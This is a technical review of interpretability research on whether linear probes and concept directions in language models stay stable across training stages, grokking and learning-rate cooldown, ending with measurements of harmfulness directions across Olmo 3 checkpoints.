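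The reason for expecting stages comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a model's weights have a probability distribution that narrows as data accumulate. With n data points, the distribution concentrates on the region that has the lowest free energy, approximately

F = n · loss + λ · log n

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC that is 5 higher. With 1,000 data points, B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 10, but its higher LLC adds a penalty of about 35, so the distribution favors A. At about 4,200 data points the two balance, and beyond that the distribution shifts quickly from A to B. Ordinary training doesn't sample from this distribution, so the theory motivates the method only by analogy. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus in the LLC, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, and treat them as boundaries between stages.

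### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs, trained on text from the same collection used to train Pythia. They used the LLC curve to divide the training run into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come close to bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
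| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form, while the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were only 0.3 nats from the best possible score for bigram statistics. This resembles the end of Pythia's bigram phase, just before most features form.

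The most relevant result for concept directions comes from LM2. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly later heads read from the part of the residual stream that earlier heads write to, using a composition score:

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV describes what the earlier head reads and writes, and W_QK describes how the later head matches positions. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to share a subspace during LM2, before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. Some of the circuit's directions had therefore changed thousands of steps before the induction heads appeared. If concept directions change at the same time, a researcher who compares probes from just before and just after LM4 could miss the change.

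The timing formula predicts that induction heads form earlier than they did in Hoogland and colleagues' model. For the model's 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives an emergence step of at most 7,800, even with one sequence per batch, but the induction heads formed after step 8,500. The formula comes from models that have MLPs and, in most cases, a vocabulary ten times as large, so it may not hold for models as small and simple as this one.

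The match between stages and changes is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the team found the stages first, then looked for changes that coincided with them. With long stages and many possible measures, some matches are likely by chance. The link to induction heads is fairly convincing because earlier work had already singled them out. But the scores of previous-token heads rise through both LM3 and LM4, so these heads keep developing past the boundary between the two stages. The fall in the LLC during LM3 is also unexplained. In the usual Bayesian account, training moves from simple solutions to complex ones, and Hoogland and colleagues consider stages with a falling LLC an open problem.

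### How reliable the boundaries are

The first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained with different random seeds. In three of the runs, the method split LM5 into further stages, but the team draws no conclusions from them because the estimates are noisy late in training.

The sampler needs careful tuning. The estimate diverges if the sampler's steps are too large and doesn't settle if they are too small. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution nearby, and the estimate then no longer describes the checkpoint. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. The sizes of the validation set and the sampler's batches mattered little in the team's tests.

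The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, but a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates with a strong enough pull, though nobody has fully explained why this works. They also sampled at a higher temperature than the theory prescribes. Changes in the estimate over training are therefore more informative than its absolute value.

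Even with a perfect LLC curve, the stage boundaries would depend on some choices. The team smooths the curve, computes its slope on a logarithmic time axis, and looks for points where the slope is zero. A peak or trough falls at the same step on any time axis, because the slope crosses zero there. But if the curve only flattens for a while and then continues in the same direction, the researcher has to decide how flat counts as a plateau, and the boundary can change with the axis, the amount of smoothing and the checkpoint spacing.

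The LLC picks up changes that simpler measures miss. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer on linear regression problems, in which the model predicts the next output from input-output pairs in the prompt. The LLC showed four stage boundaries in that run, while standard measures of curvature showed only one of them.

### A transition whose angles can be calculated

In a small enough model, one can work out how far directions turn when the model changes from one solution to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied an autoencoder that compresses six input features into two numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

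x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in a two-dimensional plane. There isn't room for six features at right angles, so training tends to place some of them at the corners of a regular polygon. The model can move quickly from one arrangement to another, and the estimated LLC changes suddenly when it does. In every transition the team observed in this model, the loss fell and the LLC rose.

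Several of these transitions are between variants of the square. As long as the four features stay at its corners, the angles between them don't change, even though the transition is clearly visible in the LLC.

The feature directions turn when a square changes to a pentagon. This can be illustrated from the geometry of the polygons alone, with every direction at length 1. The square has features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the pentagon has them at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. If the first feature stays at 0° and the new one appears at 216°, the feature at 90° moves to 72°, the one at 180° moves to 144°, and the one at 270° moves to 288°.

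| Feature | Angle in the square | Angle in the pentagon | Turn | Old probe's response to its own feature | Old probe's largest response to another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 90° | 72° | 18° | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 180° | 144° | 36° | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 270° | 288° | 18° | 0.95 | 0.59 |

According to the formula that links AUROC to the angle, these turns have little effect on AUROC. With classes three noise units apart, even the 36-degree turn lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96. The old probes therefore still work after a genuine transition, even though the model has changed how it represents everything.

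However, the formula compares inputs that contain a feature with inputs that don't, and treats everything else as plain noise. The old probe for feature 3 points at 180°, halfway between feature 3's new position and the new feature, so it responds equally to both. If exactly one of the five features is active at a time, all are equally common and there is no other noise, this probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.875, while the other three old probes still rank every example correctly. A test set from before the transition wouldn't reveal the problem, because it wouldn't contain the new feature. In a real model, an old probe could keep a high score on its original examples but start to respond to a concept that the model has only just learned.

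Procrustes alignment can't fully repair this because the angles between the features have changed. The best single rotation, 9 degrees, reduces the largest turn from 36 to 27 degrees.

Features are also much more crowded in two dimensions than in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a language model. The existing feature directions in a language model should therefore need to turn far less to make room for one more, though the model may learn thousands of features at around the same time.

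A probe can also fail in the toy model without any transition. The model's output depends on W only through WᵀW, which doesn't change when the polygon rotates, so keeping feature 1 at 0° was a convention. If noise in training slowly rotated the square by 90 degrees, every old probe would fail while the loss and the LLC stayed constant.

### Stage boundaries and concept directions

A transformer's residual stream can also be rotated, together with the matching weights, without changing the outputs. Leaving normalisation aside, such a rotation doesn't change the LLC, attention patterns or composition scores either, so these measures wouldn't detect it.

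Other studies of training stages use measures with the same limitation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists of numbers. Its two attention heads at first handled overlapping ranges of numbers, but later each specialised in its own ranges, and the LLC fell. They tracked the heads through matrices such as W_E W_V W_O W_U, which describe how attending to each token affects the score of every other token. Because these matrices map tokens to tokens, rotating the space in between does not change them.

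*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used the LLC to help explain why some models first learn a general method for regression and later switch to memorising the problems in their training set. The paper mapped this transition from the models' outputs, which show that a model has changed its solution but not whether or how its internal directions turned.

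One result does concern the geometry of activations. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during two stages in which the LLC fell, between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Each of these weights multiplies one coordinate, so the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of coordinates. A probe trained earlier on the normalised activations would lose any signal it got from the others. This change in directions coincides with LLC stages, but it took 280,000 steps, which is too gradual to call sudden.

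*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) comes closer to testing concepts at stage boundaries, where the stages appear as plateaus in the loss. Parley trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with eight symbols at each level. The model saw only the symbols of the sentence and had to predict the last one. The grammar is simple enough to calculate the expected loss at each stage from how much of the sentence's hidden structure the model can use.

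Parley trained linear probes to detect three hidden parts of the sentence's structure at four checkpoints, one for each stage, from step 1,024 to step 2,097,152. The probes could first detect each part at the stage where the model needed it to lower the loss further. This is good evidence that concepts can appear at a transition. It doesn't show whether the directions of existing concepts change, because Parley refitted the probes at each checkpoint and didn't study how the model encodes the information.

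His setup would suit that test well because the part that becomes readable by step 16,384 is also needed at the two later stages. One could freeze a probe fitted at step 16,384 and apply it at steps 262,144 and 2,097,152, alongside a probe refitted at each of those steps. Four checkpoints would be too few to show whether a direction turned quickly, so the test would also need several checkpoints within each stage and around each boundary.

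LLC estimates could supply the dates for a similar test on natural text, and the compute required would be practical for small models. The full set of estimates for the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 GPU-hours, but a version with fewer samples took about 2 TPU-hours per run. Hoogland and colleagues found that compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the version with fewer samples might take on the order of 100 TPU-hours for Pythia-160M.

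## Grokking in modular addition

Researchers can more easily test whether directions turn at a transition when they know which directions the finished model uses. They know this unusually well for small transformers that learn modular addition, where sums wrap around (modulo 113, 100 + 20 = 7). These models also grok, meaning they generalise long after fitting their training data.

### The delayed jump

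Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, using half of each table for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a separate token, so the input did not encode that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy was close to perfect after fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

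The rise took hundreds of thousands of steps, but it looks sudden in the famous plot of this run, which has a logarithmic axis.

The delay is longer when the model has less training data. On a task of combining permutations, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the model already had little data. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, models needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other changes to training.

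### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, all in a single batch, so an epoch is the same as a training step. The model does the following:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency.
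2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The readout gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For 3 + 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes (cos, sin) = (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. So 2 gets a score of 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.62.

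Adding a second frequency, k = 2, makes the correct answer stand out more, with a total of 2 against 0.40 for each of its neighbours. The real model needs several frequencies because 113 answers are crowded around the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. This model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and models with other random seeds used different sets.

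The readout takes these sines and cosines from ten directions in the 512-dimensional MLP activations, two for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly (4.73). The ten directions are therefore concept directions with a well-established causal role, though the concepts are continuous quantities rather than two classes.

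### What grows before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to define two progress measures that track the circuit's development before test accuracy improves. Both use the model's output scores, written as a sum of waves in a and b. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. Restricted loss falls as the circuit improves, and excluded loss rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit for its training examples.

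| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training and excluded loss fall, while test and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling, and the weights shrink sharply |

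The circuit therefore forms over about 8,000 epochs in which test loss hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes what the model had memorised. Until then, scores from the memorised parts can outweigh the circuit's answer on new problems.

Accuracy can jump even when the circuit grows steadily. Suppose the circuit raises the correct answer's score by m, and the memorised parts add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the 113 scores. Accuracy is about 8% when m equals s, 66% when m is 3s, and 99% when m is 5s. Shrinking noise can also make accuracy jump, and neither change requires any direction to turn.

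Other work also finds that the algorithm forms before the model generalises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs in which each hidden unit responds to a wave, and extracted each wave's phase (its starting angle). Some of these models had failed to generalise because of heavy label noise and had an accuracy of only 0.40%, but idealised models built from their phases reached 95.8%. Idealised models built from MLPs that had fitted their training data but not yet generalised also had substantial accuracy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes grokking as weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies.

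This is good evidence that the model doesn't find its algorithm at the jump, but weaker evidence that the directions stay still. Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the outputs, so they wouldn't change if the internal space rotated. The phases are more direct evidence, because a unit's phase determines how much it contributes to the cosine direction and how much to the sine direction. But the idealised models only show that the phases fit together at one checkpoint, and all the phases could still shift together later.

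### Fixed features or learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a different explanation. They propose that the network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features, and only later learns features that suit the task. In the first regime, called lazy, the output is approximately linear in the change of the weights:

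f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Early in training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) at the initial weights w₀ acts as a fixed list of features for input x, and the network only learns how to combine them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar these gradients are for two inputs. If the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, the network can fit the training data and still fail on new inputs. In the later, rich regime, the gradients themselves change.

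Directions clearly move in their main example, where a two-layer network learns a function that depends on its input only through one direction, β. The hidden units' weight vectors are initially spread evenly over all directions, but in the best solution they all lie along β. With D input dimensions, the network would need on the order of D² examples to generalise using its initial features, but only about D using learned features.

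Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. With a large α, the network can fit the data by changing its weights only slightly, so its features hardly have to change. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, grokking almost vanished at α = 0.15. This is causal evidence, although *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that changing α doesn't give comparable updates in transformers trained with adaptive optimisers.

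The two accounts also differ on weight decay. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied didn't grok without some form of regularisation. Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a small MLP with no weight decay, while its weights grew. So the idea that weight decay removes memorised parts can't explain every case of grokking.

In later measurements, features changed before the jump, which doesn't fit the strict version, where they stay fixed until then. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how many random dimensions of the last hidden layer are needed to separate the answers. On test data from three algorithmic tasks, roughly 5–50% of the total drop in this number came before test accuracy began to rise. They argue that the features improve slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly adapts to the training examples. *A Spectral Theory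 of Grokking* (2026) cites similar evidence from another task, where the NTK changed substantially before test accuracy did.

But the features do have to change at some point. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), freezing the embedding suppressed grokking, and in normal runs a regular pattern of similarities between the embeddings appeared long before the jump.

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) provides the most direct sign of late movement. It tracked the subspace of an attention matrix during grokking and found that the subspace settled only when test error fell. The circuit's directions could have turned late, or only the relative strengths of fixed directions could have changed. Suppose the matrix has two memorising directions with strengths 5 and 4 and two circuit directions with strength 3. The measured subspace contains the two strongest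 directions, which are initially the memorising ones. If their strengths shrink to 1, the circuit directions become the strongest two, and the measured subspace turns by 90 degrees although no individual direction has moved.

Memorising directions seem to disappear around this time. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained transformers to add modulo 97 and counted how many directions of each weight matrix they had to keep to stay within 10% of the original outputs. The count fell from 27–53 before the transition to 8–13 afterwards. All the models memorised their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, regardless of when that happened.

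Forcing the weights to have low rank from the start didn't make grokking happen earlier, and forcing the embedding to have low rank prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. The narrowing therefore looks more like a consequence of grokking than its cause.

### What would happen to an old probe

Suppose someone fits a probe for cos(wa) at one of the key frequencies before the jump, then applies it unchanged afterwards. If E_a is the embedding of the number a, the cosine direction in the embedding is

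p = (2/113) Σₐ cos(wa) E_a

and replacing the cosine with a sine gives the sine direction. Once the circuit has formed, the embeddings trace a circle in the plane of these two directions.

On Nanda and colleagues' account, a probe trained late in circuit formation should keep working if the directions mainly grow from then on. It may even improve, because cleanup removes other variation that the probe picks up. Its predictions could still be too large or too small, because the circle changes size. On Kumar and colleagues' account, a probe trained in the lazy phase should degrade as the network replaces the features it reads. How much it degrades depends on whether the new part of p lies along the old one.

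Weight decay makes a probe trained very early unlikely to keep working by default. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. This alone would shrink the initial embedding to 25% of its original size by epoch 1,400, and to less than 0.01% by epoch 9,400. Almost all of the final cosine direction therefore comes from later updates, which may or may not have followed the original direction.

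The circle could also rotate within its plane, like the polygons in the toy autoencoder, without changing the model's answers if the rest of the network adjusted to match. After a rotation by θ, the old probe's output would have a correlation of cos θ with the true cosine, and at 90 degrees its output would track the sine instead.

Probes for other frequencies should fail for a different reason, which is that training erases their signal. A random embedding contains some of each of the 56 possible frequencies, but the trained one has a significant amount of only six. Refitting a probe for any of the other 50 wouldn't help much.

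Nobody appears to have published this test. Chou and colleagues refitted their probes at each checkpoint, and the probes predicted the answer rather than the sine or cosine of an input. Running the test would take little extra work, since Mehendale and Chopra's setup already saves a checkpoint every 250 steps. The probe would have to be tested on held-out numbers, because the embedding has 128 coordinates for only 113 numbers, so even at random initialisation a linear probe can fit any function of the number perfectly. Fitting on, say, 90 numbers and testing on the other 23 would show whether the probe had found the circle.

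### Grokking-like delays in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so there is no clear point when they have fitted it but can't yet generalise. Two studies look for something similar to grokking in these models, but define it differently.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. They then matched groups of these texts to similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and science, and tested the model on those questions after light instruction tuning.

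They found no point at which the whole model grokked, but in the matched groups they examined, accuracy rose some time after the loss on the training texts levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model learned later. Similar texts also began to take more similar routes through the experts after their loss levelled off. The distance between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 across the four domains.

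This is limited support for the analogy. The questions were grouped by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became reliably correct, so the grouping itself produces some of the sharpness. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy began its sustained rise, and any two quantities that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly. Low loss on a text also doesn't show that the model memorised it in the usual sense, because the loss can be low before the model trains on that text.

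Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the study for testing models only after fine-tuning and for having no validation split. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on web text, and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical versions. They then split the test items by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text.

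For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy between 100 and 900 steps earlier on phrases that appeared in training than on other phrases. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the delay, but they don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn earlier without memorising any phrase. Muckatira and colleagues also chose the five from 67 test sets by keeping only those with a measurable transition and a significant delay in at least two runs. The delay is also far shorter than in modular arithmetic, where the model had completely fitted its training data long before it generalised.

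Muckatira and colleagues measured concept directions at each checkpoint by averaging the difference between the final-layer activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They computed each direction using only the phrases seen in training and tested it on the others. AUROC generally rose, most clearly for three of the five kinds of grammar. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, AUROC stayed near chance even though the model's own accuracy passed 80% in two of the three runs, so the model's behaviour improved without a clear concept direction appearing in the final layer.

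They recomputed the direction at every checkpoint but didn't measure the angle between versions, so these results don't show whether it turned. The individual differences also spread over more dimensions after the transition, but their average could still have pointed the same way.

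## Learning-rate cooldown and the OLMo 3 run

Developers choose in advance when a cooldown begins, so researchers can date this transition without looking at the activations. The loss also falls much faster during cooldown than just before it. Cooldown is therefore a good test of whether concept directions turn whenever a model improves quickly. The usual explanation for the drop in loss implies they should turn only a little. Results from a study that followed harmfulness directions through the whole Olmo 3 run broadly fit this, although the run changes its data and learning rate at the same time.

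### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a curve whose length the developer has to fix near the start of training. The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate flat for most of the run instead. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, write it as follows, with a peak rate of 1:

- η(t) = t / T_w during warmup, up to step T_w
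- η(t) = 1 from step T_w to step T_c
- η(t) = 1 − (t − T_c) / (T_end − T_c) during cooldown, from step T_c to the end

The developer can wait until the cooldown starts to choose when training will end, and can later return to the flat part of the learning-rate schedule and continue training from there.

The loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then quickly during the cooldown. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied this drop in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate over another 6,600, using the same dataset throughout. They tried several shapes for the decline, and each time the validation loss closely followed the learning rate. Lowering the rate is therefore enough to produce the drop, without better data.

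### Bouncing between the walls of a valley

In 2024, Wen and colleagues proposed that a language model's loss landscape resembles a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while moving slowly downstream. When the rate falls, the bounces shrink and the weights settle towards the floor.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, turned this picture into a model that one can solve exactly. In its simplest form, the loss is

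loss(x, y) = c(y) + ½ax²

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from the floor and a is the steepness of the walls. One step of gradient descent with noisy gradients changes x to

x′ = x − η(ax + σξ)

where σ is the size of the gradient noise and ξ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. After many steps at a constant rate, the variance s² of x stops changing, so

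s² = (1 − ηa)²s² + η²σ²

When ηa is small, this gives s² ≈ ησ²/(2a), so the typical distance from the floor is proportional to √η. The extra loss it causes is ½as² ≈ ησ²/4, which is proportional to η and doesn't depend on how steep the walls are.

Liu and colleagues checked the second result on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They trained it for 10,000 steps, decaying the learning rate over the last 1,000, and varied the final rate η. Except at the lowest final rates, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η. By this formula, decaying from the peak rate of 0.0006 to zero should lower the loss by about 0.07 nats. But the best final rate was about 0.00005, and ending closer to zero made the loss worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the short decay, in which the steps became too small before the weights had time to settle.

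Other measurements fit this picture. Dremov and colleagues compared each new gradient with the optimiser's running average of earlier ones. At the start of cooldown, the new gradients pointed slightly against the average, as one would expect if the weights were bouncing, and later they pointed slightly along it. Belloni and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model. Between two checkpoints late in the flat part, the loss dipped in the middle, so the checkpoints seemed to lie on opposite sides of a valley. From the start of cooldown to the end, the loss fell along the whole line.

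*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of Olmo models, shows that a higher learning rate made the model worse at the end of pretraining, but the later decay to zero then helped it more, which made up the difference. Much of the harm from a high rate therefore seems to be temporary.

### What settling should do to a concept direction

The valley picture concerns weights, and one more step is needed to get from weights to concept directions. Let x now stand for the model's whole displacement from the valley floor. If x is small, the activation on text i is approximately

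hᵢ ≈ hᵢ* + Jᵢx

where hᵢ* is the activation the model would have on the floor, and the matrix Jᵢ gives the effect of small weight changes on that activation. The term Jᵢx can affect a probe in three ways:

- If it is the same for every text, it moves both classes together. The concept direction stays the same, but the probe's threshold may stop working.
- If it varies from text to text within a class, it widens the class. This makes the concept harder to detect.
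- If its average differs between the classes, it changes the difference between the class means and can turn the direction.

All of these effects shrink in proportion to √η during the cooldown. This narrows the classes, so a refitted probe should improve. Suppose the class means are 3 units apart and each class would have a standard deviation of 1 without the displacement. If the displacement adds 0.44 to the variance, the standard deviation rises to 1.2 and the means are only 2.5 standard deviations apart. Removing the displacement then raises the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.98.

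Cooldown also turns the direction, but this effect is smaller than the sharpening. It only reverses the turn that the displacement caused. Suppose the displacement adds a vector at right angles to the true difference and 0.3 times as long. The measured direction is then 17 degrees from its position on the floor, and cooldown turns it back. Two checkpoints from the flat part with independent displacements of this size would be 23 degrees apart. If this picture is right, cooldown should turn a direction less than the model's ordinary jitter already does.

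The falling learning rate also reduces how far concept directions can turn. A linear cooldown to zero allows at most half as much movement as the same number of steps at the full rate.

The argument assumes that cooldown mainly removes jitter. But the model could also learn from steep parts of the landscape that it couldn't follow at a high learning rate, and that could turn a direction further. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the flat part of the learning-rate schedule would help to distinguish the two effects, because it reduces jitter without cooldown. In the example, averaging four checkpoints would bring the direction to within about 9 degrees of its position on the floor. If the cooled model's direction were much further from that average, jitter couldn't explain the turn. Ettinger and colleagues averaged four checkpoints 1,000 steps apart during the 32-billion-parameter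 Olmo 3 run, because annealing the model for each assessment would have taken too much compute.

### Evidence from cooldown runs

Dremov and colleagues came close to testing the first half of the prediction. Every 1,000 steps during cooldown, they trained a linear layer on each of the model's hidden layers to predict the next token. These linear layers are refitted probes, although predicting the next token is a much broader task than detecting one concept. The probes improved throughout cooldown, most of all in the last few layers.

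Sharpening would produce that result, but a refitted probe can improve whether or not the directions turn. Each probe also started from the model's current readout and trained on only about a million tokens, so a better readout may have given the probes for the last layers a better start. Dremov and colleagues say that the experiment led to no useful conclusions about what changes inside the model. Applying the probes from the start of cooldown unchanged at the end would have tested whether the directions turned.

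Their main experiment would provide a good baseline for such a test. For each cooldown shape, they trained nine models from the same checkpoint on the same data in different orders. The angles between the nine models' concept directions would show how much of a direction's rotation during cooldown is due to chance.

Belloni and colleagues report that the weights move much less during cooldown than during the flat part of the schedule. They measure the length of the whole weight vector, which would miss any change that left the length the same. Smaller updates are still almost guaranteed, because Adam scales its updates by the learning rate. This limits how far directions can turn but doesn't show how far they actually turn.

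When they applied principal component analysis to the weights, a single direction explained at least 40% of the movement in each phase, and the two phases had different main directions. This is consistent with the settling account, though it could also mean that cooldown takes the model somewhere new. A model that slides from the wall to the floor would move along roughly one line, and Belloni and colleagues found that the early part of cooldown follows a steeper direction than the flat part does. The 40% figure isn't very informative, because even a random walk in a high-dimensional space has about 61% of its variance along its first principal component.

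In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared different learning-rate cooldowns. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and measured the effective rank of each model's readout at the end of training. The rank was about the same whether the learning rate ended at 0% or 1% of its peak. Models that ended at 10% had a higher rank but a worse loss. Raising the peak rate had no consistent effect, slightly lowering the rank in smaller models and slightly increasing it in larger ones.

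A deeper cooldown can thus leave the readout with a somewhat lower effective rank. The rank of the last layer's activations varied much less between settings than the readout's did. These results neither show nor rule out a large rotation during cooldown, because effective rank doesn't change under rotation, and Kulkarni and colleagues compared different finished models rather than the same model before and after cooldown.

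### Olmo 3's actual schedule

Olmo 3's open checkpoints make it the most convenient place to look for such turns, but its 7-billion-parameter model wasn't trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Ettinger and colleagues used a modified cosine schedule. The first half followed a curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, and they stretched the second half to extend pretraining to 5.93 trillion.

| Stage | Tokens | Approximate steps | Learning rate | Tokens per batch |
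|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 1,414,000 | Rises to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps, then falls to 0.00003 | 4.2 million |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | 47,700 | Starts at 0.000207 and falls linearly to zero | 2.1 million |
| Long-context training | 50 billion | 11,900 | Rises to 0.000207 over 200 steps, then falls linearly to zero | 4.2 million |

The learning rate jumps about sevenfold at the start of mid-training, with no warmup. At the same step, the batch size halves and the data switch to the mid-training mix, which includes instructions and worked reasoning. About 27% of the mix is still web text, which Ettinger and colleagues kept to avoid moving too far from the pretraining data.

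Mid-training therefore begins with noisier weight updates. For an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients, a simple stand-in for Adam, Liu and colleagues find that the weights' distance from the valley floor is proportional to √(ησ), where η is the learning rate and σ is the gradient noise. Halving the batch raises σ by a factor of about 1.4, which together with the higher learning rate should roughly triple the distance once the weights have adjusted. Ettinger and colleagues list a similar quantity, the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, which at the start of mid-training is within 5% of its pretraining peak.

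If the valley picture is right, a concept direction could fluctuate more when mid-training starts and then settle as the learning rate falls. The same could happen again in the long-context stage.

### Harmfulness directions across the run

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, June 2026) reports measurements from 39 checkpoints of this model: 28 from pretraining, five from mid-training, two from long-context training, the finished base model, and three post-trained versions. The first post-trained version follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the second follows further training on preferences between answers, and the third is the final Instruct model.

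They took harmful prompts in seven categories (discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence) from the BeaverTails dataset. For each category, they used 1,000 prompts to find the direction and about 150 to test it. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At every checkpoint, they computed the difference between the harmful and harmless class means at layer 15. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mix of the seven categories.

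They then measured the cosine between the directions at every pair of checkpoints. The resulting matrix has three blocks of similar directions:

- early and middle pretraining
- late pretraining up to the finished base model
- the post-trained models

Similarity declines gradually with training distance within a block and more steeply between blocks. All seven categories follow nearly the same pattern. The largest single shift is between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, after which the directions barely change.

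*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found the same pattern for a different concept in Olmo models, so the big shift is less likely to be specific to harmfulness or to these prompts.

The middle block is the most relevant to cooldown. It covers the last sampled part of pretraining, mid-training and the long-context stage, so it includes two sudden rises in the learning rate, two decays to zero and two changes of data. None of these produced a boundary as clear as the ones inside pretraining and at fine-tuning. This is the best available evidence that cooldown doesn't turn concept directions very far.

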